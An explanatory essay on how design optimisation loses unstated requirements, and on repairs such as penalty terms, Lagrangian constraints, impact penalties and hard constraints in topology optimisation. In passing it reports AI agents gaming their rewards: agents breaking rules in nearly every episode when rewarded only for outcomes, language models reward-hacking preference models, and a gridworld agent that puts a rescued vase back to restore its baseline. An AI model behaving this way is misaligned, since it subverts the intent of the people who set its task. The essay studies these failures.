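# Repairing a single engineering objective with penalties, constraints, Pareto search and human selection

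## How a requirement gets lost when an engineering goal becomes an objective

Design optimisation is the use of numerical search to choose the dimensions, materials or layout of an engineered product. An engineer describes the product with a set of numbers, picks one quantity to minimise or maximise, such as mass or cost, states the limits the design must respect, and runs an algorithm to find the best combination. Numerical optimisation first emerged in operations research, which deals with prices, schedules and distribution networks, and engineers now apply it to wings, circuits, bridges and chemical processes. Its weak point is that people write down only some of what they want from a product, and the algorithm works only on what they wrote. Engineers have several standard ways to repair this, but it is disputed whether these methods solve the problem or only postpone it.

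The basic vocabulary is that of Martins and Ning (2022), in *Engineering Design Optimization*, a university textbook. The design variables, x, are the numbers the optimiser may change, such as the thickness of a plate; the count of those it can change independently is the number of degrees of freedom. The objective, f(x), is the quantity the optimiser has to make as small or as large as possible, and it must be a single number, since otherwise the algorithm could not always rank two designs. Constraints are conditions on the design, either inequalities, g(x) ≤ 0, or equalities, h(x) = 0. A design that meets all of them is feasible. The full written problem is then:

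minimise f(x) by varying x, subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0.

The formulation is that statement together with any penalty terms in f, which are extra terms that make the objective worse when a design does something undesirable. A requirement is anything that must be true of a design for it to be acceptable, whether or not anyone has written it down. An omitted requirement is one that appears nowhere in the formulation, whether in the objective, a penalty or a constraint.

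In conventional design, as Martins and Ning describe it, engineers look at each successive design, decide whether it is good enough, and change it using intuition and experience. In optimisation, the algorithm makes the changes and evaluates each design strictly by the values of f, g and h. This removes a safeguard against omissions. An engineer who would never draw a bracket with its bolts out of a spanner's reach does not need that rule in writing, because she follows it by habit. When an algorithm makes the changes instead, the rule is lost unless someone writes it into the formulation. The textbook warns that the first formulation is unlikely to yield a valid and practical design, and that engineers must assess the result at the end and often reformulate the problem.

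### What an optimiser does with a quantity outside the formulation

If a property of a design, such as the hours a technician needs to inspect it, is left out of the objective and the constraints, it has no effect on the search, even though it still depends on the design variables. Any gain in the objective, however small, then outweighs any loss in the omitted property. If one feasible design is a gram lighter than another but takes ten hours longer to inspect, a search for minimum mass returns the lighter one, and it would do the same if the difference were a thousand hours.

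In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned that a system optimising an objective that depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a set of attributes, scaled so that more of each is better, and each attribute has a minimum value. A cost function that rises with every attribute limits what is achievable. The optimiser receives a proxy for what people value, which rises with some of the attributes and ignores the others. Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every ignored attribute is at its minimum there.

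To prove this by contradiction, suppose an ignored attribute k ended above its floor. Lowering it by a small amount ε frees some of the budget, which can be used to raise one of the mentioned attributes by a small amount δ. The new state is feasible and scores higher on the proxy, so the old state cannot have been the optimum.

The theorem may only partly apply to engineering, because it assumes that everything competes for one budget. Metal is such a budget for a bracket, since adding it makes the bracket stiffer but heavier. Inspection often doesn't draw on that budget. Whether a technician can get a probe to a weld depends on where the weld is, and moving it may add no mass. Minimising mass then pushes inspection time neither up nor down, so inspection time depends on where the search happens to end. It may be bad, but it need not be the worst possible. The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous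 optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises another doubt about Russell's sentence. The effect is likely when the optimiser drives its own variables to unusual values, but it might not be when those variables need only reach plausible ones. For example, a search for the lightest possible bracket drives mass to an unusual value, but the search need not do so if any bracket under 3 kg is acceptable.

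Pushing an ignored attribute to its floor does not always leave people worse off than before. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) considers two goods, x and y, whose true value is x + y, under a budget of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An optimiser that maximises x alone ends at roughly x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who started with three units of each drops from a total of 6 to 4.25, but someone who started with two of each rises from 4 to 4.25. Both end up below the best attainable total of about 6.6. On Neth's analysis, a loss relative to the starting point is certain if some ignored feature is above its floor today and every state with that feature at its floor is worse than the present one. Redesigns of a working product often fit this description. Technicians can already inspect the old part and the foundry can already cast it, so a replacement that fails on either count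 is worse, however light it is.

Omitting a requirement can also make the result look better. Removing a constraint enlarges the feasible region, so the optimum usually improves or at least stays the same. An engineer who compares two formulations only by their objective values will therefore tend to favour the one that omits more.

Omitting a requirement sometimes leaves the objective value unchanged. A constraint is active when the optimal design meets it exactly, with no margin; Martins and Ning point out that removing an inactive constraint would not change the solution. Such a requirement can be missing from a formulation without anyone noticing until new data make it bind. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OptArgus*, encountered this problem in optimisation models that large language models had written from verbal descriptions. The usual way to check such a model is to compare its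 optimal value with a reference answer. Operations-research experts labelled 6,292 of these machine-written problems, and for some of the language models up to 31.1% of the problems that passed the check still contained a structural fault. Not all of the faults are omissions (one common type lets a variable that should be a whole number take fractional values), but the paper gives a missing non-binding constraint as one example of a fault the check cannot catch.

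### Three ways a requirement goes missing

Some requirements are absent because nobody thought of stating them. In an extreme case from the textbook, a minimum-weight problem has no lower limit on thickness, so the optimiser will choose negative sizes because they yield negative weight. Engineers take such a limit for granted. *TACIT* (Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) attributes many faulty industrial models to tacit knowledge of this kind, which a business's experts use daily but may never fully articulate while the model is being built. In its example, a factory makes x motors and assembles y machines, each of which needs one motor. The formulation maximises 2x + 5y subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4, in whole numbers, but omits the condition x ≥ y. Its optimum is three machines and no motors, which scores 15, while the sensible plan of two of each scores 14. The missing condition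 is obvious to anyone who knows what a motor is for, which is presumably why nobody stated it. Using a language model to write the formulation does not solve the problem, because requirements absent from the problem description "cannot readily be reflected in the resulting formulation".

In other cases people know the requirement but cannot turn it into a function of the design variables. Planners of public systems complained of this in the 1970s. Liebman (1976), in *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, wrote that their problems had "fuzzy constraints and vague multiple objectives". Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, judged that optimisation models were often not very useful in that field, partly because the formulations failed to capture important elements of the plan. Rittel and Webber (1973),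 in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, had made the stronger claim that problems of social policy cannot be definitively described at all. They contrasted these with the "tame" problems that science had developed to deal with. Designing a bracket is much closer to a tame problem than setting housing policy is, so their claim does not transfer to engineering without further argument.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the hard-to-measure case with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Suppose the true value is the sum of the four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares is at most 100. The optimiser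 ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement quality and nothing for the other two, a total of 14.1. An even split, 5 of each, would have given 20. The same paper mentions high engineering cost as a separate source of incomplete objectives. Optimisation repeats its analysis many times, so a requirement that only a slow simulation can evaluate may be left out even though somebody knows exactly how to compute it.

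The last way to lose a requirement is to substitute a rough proxy for it. Martins and Ning note that minimising a vehicle's weight may make it too expensive to manufacture. If the engineer used low weight as a proxy for low cost, the formulation omits cost itself. This is harder to spot than a plain gap because the formulation appears to cover cost. A proxy can also fail despite being right about nearly every design. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes two trains approaching a junction with two switches, which allow four settings. People value the settings at 0.9 (both trains go straight on), 0.7 and 0.4 (one train turns) and 0 (both turn and collide). If a proxy matches the first three values but rates the collision at 1.0, an optimiser that maximises it picks the collision. The example is contrived, with the single error placed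 where it does most harm. But because an optimiser selects the option with the highest score, it will find any error that gives a bad design the top score.

### The specification problem

AI safety researchers use the term "specification problem" for the difficulty of specifying the behaviour one wants, and only that behaviour, in a complex domain. Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed it in a joint 2019 post while arguing for more work on AI systems that contain no model of human preferences or approval, partly because people could then audit the outputs more independently. Such a system cannot use human preferences to work out what would be useful, so a person, or another system that does not model people, must transform each useful task into a well-specified, human-independent one.

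They acknowledge how hard this is. They write that explicit specifications, such as an optimisation objective, are fragile because such specifications usually leave out things we care about. They treat this as common knowledge and offer no count to support "usually". They also doubt that a task can be wholly independent of people. A mass transit system is for people to use, so it seems difficult to specify the task of designing one without modelling passengers at all.

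An ordinary structural optimiser already works under the conditions that Kumar and Garrabrant describe. It contains no model of the technician or the foundry, and engineers do all the work of translating the goal into an objective beforehand. Engineering practice is therefore a fair place to see what happens when that translation is incomplete.

### Five brackets

In an invented example, a firm needs a cast metal bracket and has five candidate designs. Deflection is the distance the bracket bends under its working load.

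| Design | Mass (kg) | Deflection (mm) | Inspection time (h) | Can the foundry cast it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 9.0 | 6 | yes |
| B | 2.60 | 6.0 | 5 | yes |
| C | 3.00 | 3.0 | 7 | yes |
| D | 2.70 | 6.2 | 1 | yes |
| E | 2.65 | 6.1 | 1.5 | no |

The users need a deflection of at most 6.5 mm, an inspection of at most 2 hours, and a part that the foundry can cast. A bends too far and takes too long to inspect. B and C are stiff enough, but each takes far more than 2 hours to inspect. E meets both limits, but the foundry cannot cast it, so only D meets all three requirements.

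If the formulation is only "minimise mass", the optimiser returns A, at 2.00 kg. D is 0.70 kg heavier and ranks fourth out of five, so it looks like a poor design by mass alone.

The three omitted requirements fare differently. A has the worst deflection in the table, as one would expect, because a stiffer bracket usually needs more metal. It takes 6 hours to inspect, against a limit of 2, but minimising mass did not cause this, and C takes even longer. The foundry can cast A only by luck. Any of the three routes could explain why inspection time was missing, and the optimiser would return A in each case. Perhaps nobody asked the maintenance crew, or the engineer knew of the limit but had no formula for calculating inspection time from a shape, or she assumed that a lighter bracket would be simpler and so quicker to check.

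The usual repairs are to add a penalty term to the mass, to impose hard constraints, to search for the best trade-offs among several objectives, to generate different designs that are nearly as light, and to let a person choose among the candidates.

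## Penalty terms and the problem of choosing their weights

The simplest repair is to charge the design for whatever it does badly. An engineer who has left out a requirement adds it to the objective, multiplied by a constant, and has the optimiser minimise

f(x) + c·g(x).

Here f is the original objective, g measures the thing to discourage, and c is a weight the engineer picks before the search starts. A term of this kind is called a fixed penalty. In the bracket example, f is mass, g is deflection, and the weight, w, is in kilograms per millimetre. Setting w = 0.1 means the engineer would accept up to 100 g of extra metal to reduce the deflection by one millimetre.

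The weight is therefore a rate of exchange between mass and deflection. The users of the bracket asked instead for a deflection of at most 6.5 mm, and that limit doesn't appear in mass + w·deflection. The lightest bracket that meets the limit is B, at 2.60 kg, but no value of w leads the optimiser to it. With w below 1/6 the optimiser returns A, which bends 9 mm, and with w above 1/6 it returns C, which bends only 3 mm but weighs 3 kg. At exactly 1/6, A and C tie on a score of 3.5, and B scores 3.6.

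### Trade-offs that no fixed weight can reach

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper about training neural networks, prove that the same thing can happen on a smooth problem with infinitely many candidates instead of five. The task is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. Over this range cos x falls as x grows, while sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x the constraint allows. This is x = arcsin ε, where the objective equals √(1 − ε²). For ε = 0.5, x is about 0.52 and the objective about 0.87.

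With a fixed penalty, the task is to minimise cos x + c·sin x. The second derivative, −cos x − c·sin x, is negative everywhere inside the interval, so the minimum must be at one of the two ends. The function's value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. If c is below 1, the optimiser returns π/2, where sin x is 1 and the design breaks the constraint whatever ε is. If c is above 1, it returns 0, which meets the constraint with room to spare but has the worst objective value in the range. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight yields arcsin ε.

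The Lagrange multiplier is the rate at which the best objective value improves as one loosens the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues show that it works as the penalty weight when the objective and the inequality constraints are convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, and any equality constraints are linear. It fails on the cosine problem, where it equals ε/√(1 − ε²), or about 0.58 for ε = 0.5. With that weight, the penalised curve is an arch, and its only flat point, arcsin ε, is its maximum rather than its minimum.

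A plot of every candidate, with the objective on one axis and the penalised quantity on the other, explains both failures. Low values are good on both axes, and the best available trade-offs form a curve called the Pareto front. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight line, whose slope depends on the weight, towards the low corner to the last position where it still touches a candidate. With the right slope, the line can stop at any point on a curve that bulges towards that corner, but it always stops at an end of a curve that bulges away. The front of the cosine problem is a quarter circle that bulges away, and B lies 0.1 kg above the straight line joining A to C.

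*Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms* (2024) credits the geometric explanation to Das and Dennis (1997) and proves that on one family of discrete test problems, even infinitely many weights leave part of the front uncovered. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls weighted sums problematic when the shape of the front is unknown. It usually is unknown, because finding out whether the front is non-convex near a given limit would mean solving the constrained problem first.

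It is harder to say how often this matters in practice. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (2019), on ceramic components, warns that weighted sums may miss relevant compromise designs but considers them usually well suited to approximating the front roughly. In path planning, Mitchell and Sastry acknowledged that their weighted-sum method might miss a feasible path, but reported that this had caused no trouble in their experiments. *An efficient method for multiobjective optimal control* (2009) disputes their optimism and presents a published test problem whose front has non-convex stretches. Such gaps are easy to overlook because a weighted sum always returns some design, and nothing about that design shows that the search missed a better compromise.

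### Finding the weight, or letting it adjust itself

Even where a suitable weight exists, the engineer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to classify images, using a fixed penalty to try to keep at most half of its connections active. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% of the connections active, and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. They then repeatedly halved the interval between these weights on a logarithmic scale, getting 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0% and 46.9% before a weight of about 0.22 gave 50.5%, within their tolerance of one percentage point. The search took seven full training runs. The resulting weight seldom carries over to the next problem, because its effect depends on the units and scale of both the objective and the penalized quantity. With several penalties, the engineer has to tune all the weights together.

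The example is stronger evidence that hitting a target level is laborious than that missing it does much harm. The paper describes the 25.3% network as sacrificing performance, but that network's training accuracy was 99.97%, compared with 99.99% for the final network. Someone who needed only "at most half" could have stopped after two runs. Overshooting matters more in the bracket example, where C is 0.4 kg heavier than B.

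The alternative they favour is to state the limit, g(x) ≤ ε, and let the weight adjust itself during the search. The simplest version, the Lagrangian approach, works as follows:

1. Set the weight, now written λ, to zero, so that the search begins with the objective alone.
2. Measure the violation, g(x) − ε, at the current design. It is negative if the design has margin to spare.
3. Replace λ with λ + η·(g(x) − ε), where η is a small step size, or with zero if the result is negative.
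4. Change x by a small step that reduces f(x) + λ·(g(x) − ε), and return to step 2.

λ grows while the design violates the limit, which gives the violation more weight in the search. It shrinks once the design has margin, so the objective regains influence. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which λ stays at its starting value.

They compared fixed weights with the Lagrangian approach on a classifier for 400 points, half in each of two classes. The classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as step sizes. None of the fixed weights landed on 70%. The 14 smallest left the average between 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. The Lagrangian approach reached the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of 84%, compared with 74% for the nearest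 fixed weight. The grid put fixed weights at a disadvantage, because it had no values between 1 and 2.15 and the self-adjusting weight settled at 1.83. They concede that a finer search might well have found a good fixed weight in that gap. The test does show that the choice of step size matters much less than the choice of fixed weight, because the step size affects how the search reaches the limit but doesn't change the limit.

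On the cosine problem, the plain version of the method either oscillates or gets stuck at one end of the interval. It converges only with strong damping, which makes λ respond to the size of the present violation as well as to the accumulated total. With damping, it found arcsin ε at every level of ε tested, but the damping is another setting to tune. Each run also takes about 5% longer on the probability task and under 2% longer on the network with the limit on active connections.

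Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may describe the problem better when the quantity is a preference, or a proxy with no clear threshold, because a hard limit would then be arbitrary. They also grant that fixed penalties are simple to use and often good enough, that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and that a model which meets a requirement on its training data may break it on new data. They reply that fixed penalties share the last two problems. This seems right for new data, and it applies to brackets too, since neither a penalty nor a limit on simulated deflection protects against a load that nobody simulated.

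Their best argument against fixed weights concerns accountability more than numerical performance. An engineer who raises the deflection limit from 6.5 to 7 mm has visibly relaxed a requirement, and the users can object. If she lowers the weight w from 0.3 to 0.2 instead, she also relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. This would be true even if finding the right weight took no effort.

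### Charging only for violations

Their critique exempts an older kind of penalty, which charges for breaking a limit and for nothing else:

f(x) + c·max(0, g(x) − ε).

A design within the limit incurs no penalty, however close to the limit it is. For the brackets, the objective becomes mass + w·max(0, deflection − 6.5). A exceeds the limit by 2.5 mm and scores 2.00 + 2.5w, while the other four score their mass. The optimiser returns B for any w above 0.24, so the engineer now only needs to choose a weight that is large enough.

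The same change repairs the cosine problem. With a penalty of c·max(0, sin x − ε), no x up to arcsin ε is penalised, so the penalty no longer pushes the solution back to zero. The only other possible solution is the far end of the interval, where the score is c·(1 − ε). For ε = 0.5, the correct answer scores better whenever c exceeds about 1.73. The minimum weight needed still depends on the problem, and a very large weight can make the search numerically awkward. Many algorithms also work better if the penalty is proportional to the square of the violation, because the total then has no kink at the limit. But tiny violations then add almost nothing to the total, so the optimiser tends to stop slightly on the wrong side of the limit.

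*Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes a variant that multiplies a design's overall quality score by a factor between 0 and 1 for each violation, instead of adding penalty terms. A design that breaks no limit keeps its full score.

*RLVP* (2026) tested penalties of this sort on AI agents, using rules that have no bearing on whether the agent completes its task, such as a rule against calling customers outside business hours. Agents rewarded only for the outcome of system-administration and customer-service tasks solved them but broke such rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for each checkable violation reduced the violation rate almost to zero, while the success rate stayed high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not simply become passive. The tasks were controlled stand-ins for real deployments, and the result rests on three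 training runs per condition, but the effect is large.

Somebody had written down every rule in that test, and a program could check each one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) deals with faults that are not known beforehand. It studies language models trained to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts what people will prefer. The training procedure added penalties as it went on, including one for "pre-emptive insight attribution" in counselling at step 5 and one for "circular pseudo-profound dialogue" in fiction at step 10, and it reintroduced some that it had dropped. The penalised faults became less common than in training on the reward model alone, but each fault needed a name and a judge to detect it before a penalty could act on it. The bracket has the same limitation, since B fully satisfies the deflection penalty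 and still takes 5 hours to inspect.

### Penalties that name no requirement

Some researchers have tried to escape the need for names. Their method is to charge an agent for changing the world at all, on the assumption that most unwanted effects are changes of some kind. These are side-effect or impact penalties, and they come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out to discourage side effects "without explicitly penalizing every possible disruption". At each step their agent receives

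reward − β·d(current state, baseline state),

where the baseline is a state to compare with, d measures how far the world has departed from it, and β is a fixed weight. Ideally, an agent crossing a room would walk around a vase, because breaking it costs more than the detour, but an agent told to make an omelette would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the charge.

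Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, cite an observation by Shah and colleagues that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. The present state of a room therefore contains information about requirements that nobody has listed, and a penalty on change uses that information. This is a reason to expect the penalty to work, but the designer still has to choose the baseline, the measure and the weight, and each choice can bring back part of the specification problem.

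The obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld, a small simulated board, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline and a penalty on lost possibilities took the dish off the belt. An agent with no penalty left it alone most of the time. Another candidate is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline caused a different fault in a world where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to restore the baseline.

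Krakovna and colleagues therefore prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in its latest step. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts this baseline for a more recent agent because it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction. How well it works also depends on the situation. If a car is on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee on the seats adds nothing to the penalty. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, letting in wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door again. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door and does not remove the penalty when it closes the door. The designer wants the agent to undo accidental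 effects but leave the intended ones in place, and telling these apart requires knowing what the task was for.

The distance measure raises a similar difficulty. The crudest measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, which makes breaking one vase as bad as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every state s and asks how much harder it has become to reach:

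d = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(current, s)),

where R(a, s) is 1 if the agent is already at s, lower the longer it needs to get there from a, and 0 if it cannot get there at all. Breaking a hundred vases closes off more states than breaking one, and so costs more. Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary goals and charges for any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue them. In the gridworlds, both measures combined with the stepwise baseline avoided stealing the sushi, re-breaking the vase and pushing a box into a corner from which the agent could not retrieve it.

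Neither measure distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller maximises output and pays a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The controller may choose a reaction that yields a small amount of toxic waste over one that yields a larger amount of harmless oxygen. Tuning the weight does not help, since a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one allows the toxic release. The designer can add toxicity to the measure, but then she has specified the requirement herself. Attainable utility preservation has a further limitation. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that it protects the agent's own options, which may not overlap with those of the people nearby.

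Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that attainable utility preservation provides no principled way to choose the penalty's weight. This problem is not visible in the gridworld results because Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the weight β for each penalty and each world, then kept the one that did best on a performance score. That score reflected what the designer really wanted and was hidden from the agent. A designer who has forgotten a requirement has no such score. Overman and Bayati instead raise the weight after each observed harm and lower it otherwise, and in their tests the rate of harm stayed close to the target they had set. Their method works only for harms that somebody can recognise and record when they occur.

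In some cases no weight works well. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this directly in four gridworlds. It compares a cautious policy known to be safe, a policy that exploits errors in the reward, and the policy the designer intended, and checks whether any penalty weight on departure from the cautious policy would rank the intended one first. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of world, distance measure and type of policy. In 9 of the 16 combinations of world and distance measure, no trial had such a weight, and in one world, Rocks and Diamonds, no trial had one under any distance measure. The intended policy also departs from the cautious one, so a penalty large enough to rule out the exploit can rule out the intended policy too.

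The choice of measure can matter, however. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments and found that penalizing departure in the situations a policy brings about consistently worked better than penalizing departure in its individual actions. Developers of language models often use a related penalty for drifting from the model they started with. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), they often adjust its weight during training to hold the drift near a target, much as the Lagrangian approach does. The target limits how far the model changes but doesn't determine which changes it makes. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly looked for side effects in language-model agents at evaluation time. There is therefore less evidence on training such agents with impact penalties.

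An engineer redesigning a bracket could penalize each new design for its distance from the old part, which already works. This might protect requirements that nobody has thought of, which a deflection penalty cannot do. But if she measures distance by how much metal has moved, shifting one bolt behind a rib adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if it adds hours to every inspection. The penalty would also discourage the changes that make the redesign worth doing. Deflection is easier to handle because engineers already know to consider it, have a formula for it, and can sensibly trade some of it against mass. They could add a penalty for inspection time too, once someone asks the maintenance crew about it and works out how to calculate it. But even if engineers could calculate castability, trading it against mass would make little sense, because no saving in weight makes up for a bracket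 that the foundry cannot produce.

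## Hard constraints and what they leave open

If no saving in mass can make up for a bracket that the foundry cannot cast, castability needs to be a hard constraint. A hard constraint removes every design that fails it, however good the objective value, and the optimiser picks the best of the rest. For example, the method in *Computationally Efficient Data-Driven Topology Design Independent from High-Infoentropy Initial Dataset* (2026) discards any layout that has features thinner than a set length or disconnected pieces of material before calculating its performance.

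Requiring a deflection of at most 6.5 mm removes bracket A from the five, so the optimiser returns B, as it did when the penalty applied only to violations. B still takes 5 hours to inspect.

### Why the best design has no margin

B has half a millimetre to spare only because the engineer had five designs to choose from. When dimensions can vary continuously, the optimiser can usually use spare margin to improve the objective. Suppose the bracket is a flat plate whose thickness is the only design variable, and that a plate 10 mm thick weighs 3 kg and bends 3 mm. Mass is proportional to thickness, while deflection is inversely proportional to the cube of thickness. At 8 mm the plate weighs 2.40 kg and bends 5.9 mm, which is within the 6.5 mm limit, so the optimiser keeps thinning it. It stops at a thickness of 7.73 mm and a mass of 2.32 kg, where the deflection is exactly 6.5 mm and the constraint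 is active.

An engineer drawing the plate by hand might have chosen 9 mm to be safe. The extra metal would have allowed for things she never calculated, such as corrosion or a careless casting. The optimiser removes all of it because the formulation gives it no value. If the foundry then delivers a plate 2% thinner than drawn, it bends 6.9 mm and fails.

When a constraint is active, an error in its formula can also make the design fail the real requirement. Suppose the deflection formula treats the bolts as perfectly rigid, and the real bracket bends 5% further than calculated. The 9 mm plate would still pass easily, but the optimised one would fail. The engineer can restore a margin by lowering the deflection limit, say to 6 mm, but she then has to decide which errors to allow for and how large they might be.

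### The price of a limit

For the plate, the lowest mass that meets a deflection limit of ε millimetres is 3·(3/ε)^(1/3) kilograms. At ε = 6.5, loosening the limit reduces this mass by about 0.119 kg per millimetre. That rate is the Lagrange multiplier, which economists call a shadow price. At that rate, loosening the limit to 7 mm would save about 59 g, and the true saving is 57 g. The engineer can now ask the users whether half a millimetre of extra deflection is worth 57 g to them. With a fixed penalty, she would have had to choose the exchange rate before the search, whereas here the optimiser calculates it from the limit she sets.

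The multiplier holds only for small changes to the limit. Among the five brackets, loosening the limit from 6.5 to 7 mm changes nothing, so the multiplier is zero, even though the limit makes the chosen bracket 0.6 kg heavier than A. Tightening it to just under 6 mm would force a switch to C and add another 0.4 kg. Multipliers also exist only for constraints that someone has written. D is 100 g heavier than B but saves 4 hours at every inspection. The users would surely want to know this, but no multiplier in this formulation shows it.

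### Topology optimisation with stiffness as the only goal

Topology optimisation software calculates where material should go in a part. It divides a block of space into small elements and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The usual objective is to minimise compliance, the load multiplied by the displacement it causes, so that the part is stiff. A limit on total volume stops the software from filling the whole block. In *An open source Python code for three-dimensional topology optimization in single precision* (Pedrini, Andrade and Ferro, 2026), an element's stiffness varies with the cube of its density, so a half-dense element provides about an eighth of the stiffness for half the material. This pushes the densities towards 0 or 1.

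With millions of densities to adjust, the software can exploit very small gains in stiffness, regardless of their effect on the part's other properties. According to *STORX* (2026), the mathematically optimal layouts often contain tiny features, disconnected fragments or half-dense regions that are "impossible, or prohibitively expensive, to fabricate and verify". *Lattice Structure Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) compared lattices for metal printing with and without manufacturing terms in the formulation. Optimising for performance alone readily produced unsupported overhangs, sealed cavities and channels too restricted for removing leftover powder. Engineers have long known about these faults and have developed a standard constraint for many of them.

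### Minimum member size

The robust formulation is a common way to prevent thin members. The software first averages the densities over a small radius, then applies a threshold that turns the averaged densities back into solid and void. A high threshold gives an eroded version of the part, with every member slightly too thin, and a low threshold gives a dilated version. The software optimises the worst-performing of the eroded, intermediate and dilated versions. Because a very thin member disappears when eroded, a design gains no advantage from including one.

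The engineer sets the minimum size only indirectly, through the averaging radius and the thresholds. *Note on the minimum length scale and its defining parameters* (Trillet, Duysinx and Fernández, 2021) calls finding these values time-consuming and cumbersome, and derives formulas for them. For example, with thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the smallest permitted radius is half the averaging radius.

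Pedrini and colleagues measured how this protection changes the compliance of a cantilever, a beam fixed at one end. On a mesh of about 4 million elements, the robust version had 6.3% more compliance than the ordinary version when both were made exactly as designed, and 31% less when both were eroded. On a coarser mesh, it had 9.0% more as designed and only about 5% less when eroded.

They found a much larger difference in a force inverter, a flexible mechanism whose output moves against the direction of the input force. On the fine mesh, erosion removed 98% of the ordinary inverter's output movement and 1.7% of the robust one's. The ordinary optimum used thin necks of material as hinges, and erosion cut through them. On the coarse mesh, the same erosion removed only 24% of the ordinary inverter's movement, although the researchers had predicted a loss of more than half. How much margin an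 optimiser uses up can therefore depend on how finely it can shape the part.

Another encoding adds two constraint functions, one for the thinnest solid feature and one for the narrowest gap. Arrieta, Romano and Johnson (2025), in *Hyperparameter-free minimum-lengthscale constraints for topology optimization*, tested it mainly on photonic devices, which guide light through patterns of silicon. Their device for converting one pattern of light into another had features one pixel (10 nanometres) wide before they imposed a minimum of 8 pixels. The constraints made the objective 3% worse with one optimisation algorithm and 1% better with another. The improvement was probably because the second search continued for longer.

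With a minimum size of 16 pixels, one design satisfied both constraint functions, but a separate measuring program found solid features of 15 pixels and gaps of 13. The mismatch affected less than 0.06% of the pixels. Arrieta and colleagues removed it by making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter and running 15 more iterations. They call such constraints "only a proxy for the true fabrication constraints", partly because there is no single definition of the width of an irregular shape. When a design satisfies the constraint functions but violates the factory's rule, the user has to adjust the tolerance by hand or set a larger minimum size than necessary.

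### Overhangs in 3D printing

A 3D printer builds a part in layers, and material that extends too far past the layer below may collapse or distort. Temporary supports prevent this, but they use extra material and somebody has to remove them. A typical constraint therefore requires every downward-facing surface to rise at 45 degrees or more from the horizontal.

Some programs check each layer against the one beneath it. *Topology optimization for additive manufacturing with length scale, overhang, and building orientation* (Kumar and Fernández, 2022) uses a test that needs less computation and looks only at the slope of the surface near each element. Small triangles hanging point-down from the part pass this test because their sides are steep enough, but the printer would have to start each one in mid-air. The triangles form early, when half-dense elements at the tips still make the slopes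 look acceptable, and the optimiser cannot remove them later. Because the triangles carry almost no load, Kumar and Fernández shrink them by suspending the overhang constraint for a few iterations, then use a separate program to find and delete what remains.

Their method also combines the slope tests for all N elements into one constraint on a generalised mean,

(average of sᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where sᵢ measures how far element i overhangs, and p is 60 or more. A high p brings this mean close to the worst value, but it stays below that value unless all the elements are equal. A few surfaces can therefore break the rule while the part as a whole passes. Pedrini and colleagues used the same device, with p = 16, in a rule that no neighbourhood of a part should be more than 60% solid. The finished design met the combined constraint, yet its densest neighbourhood was 87% solid.

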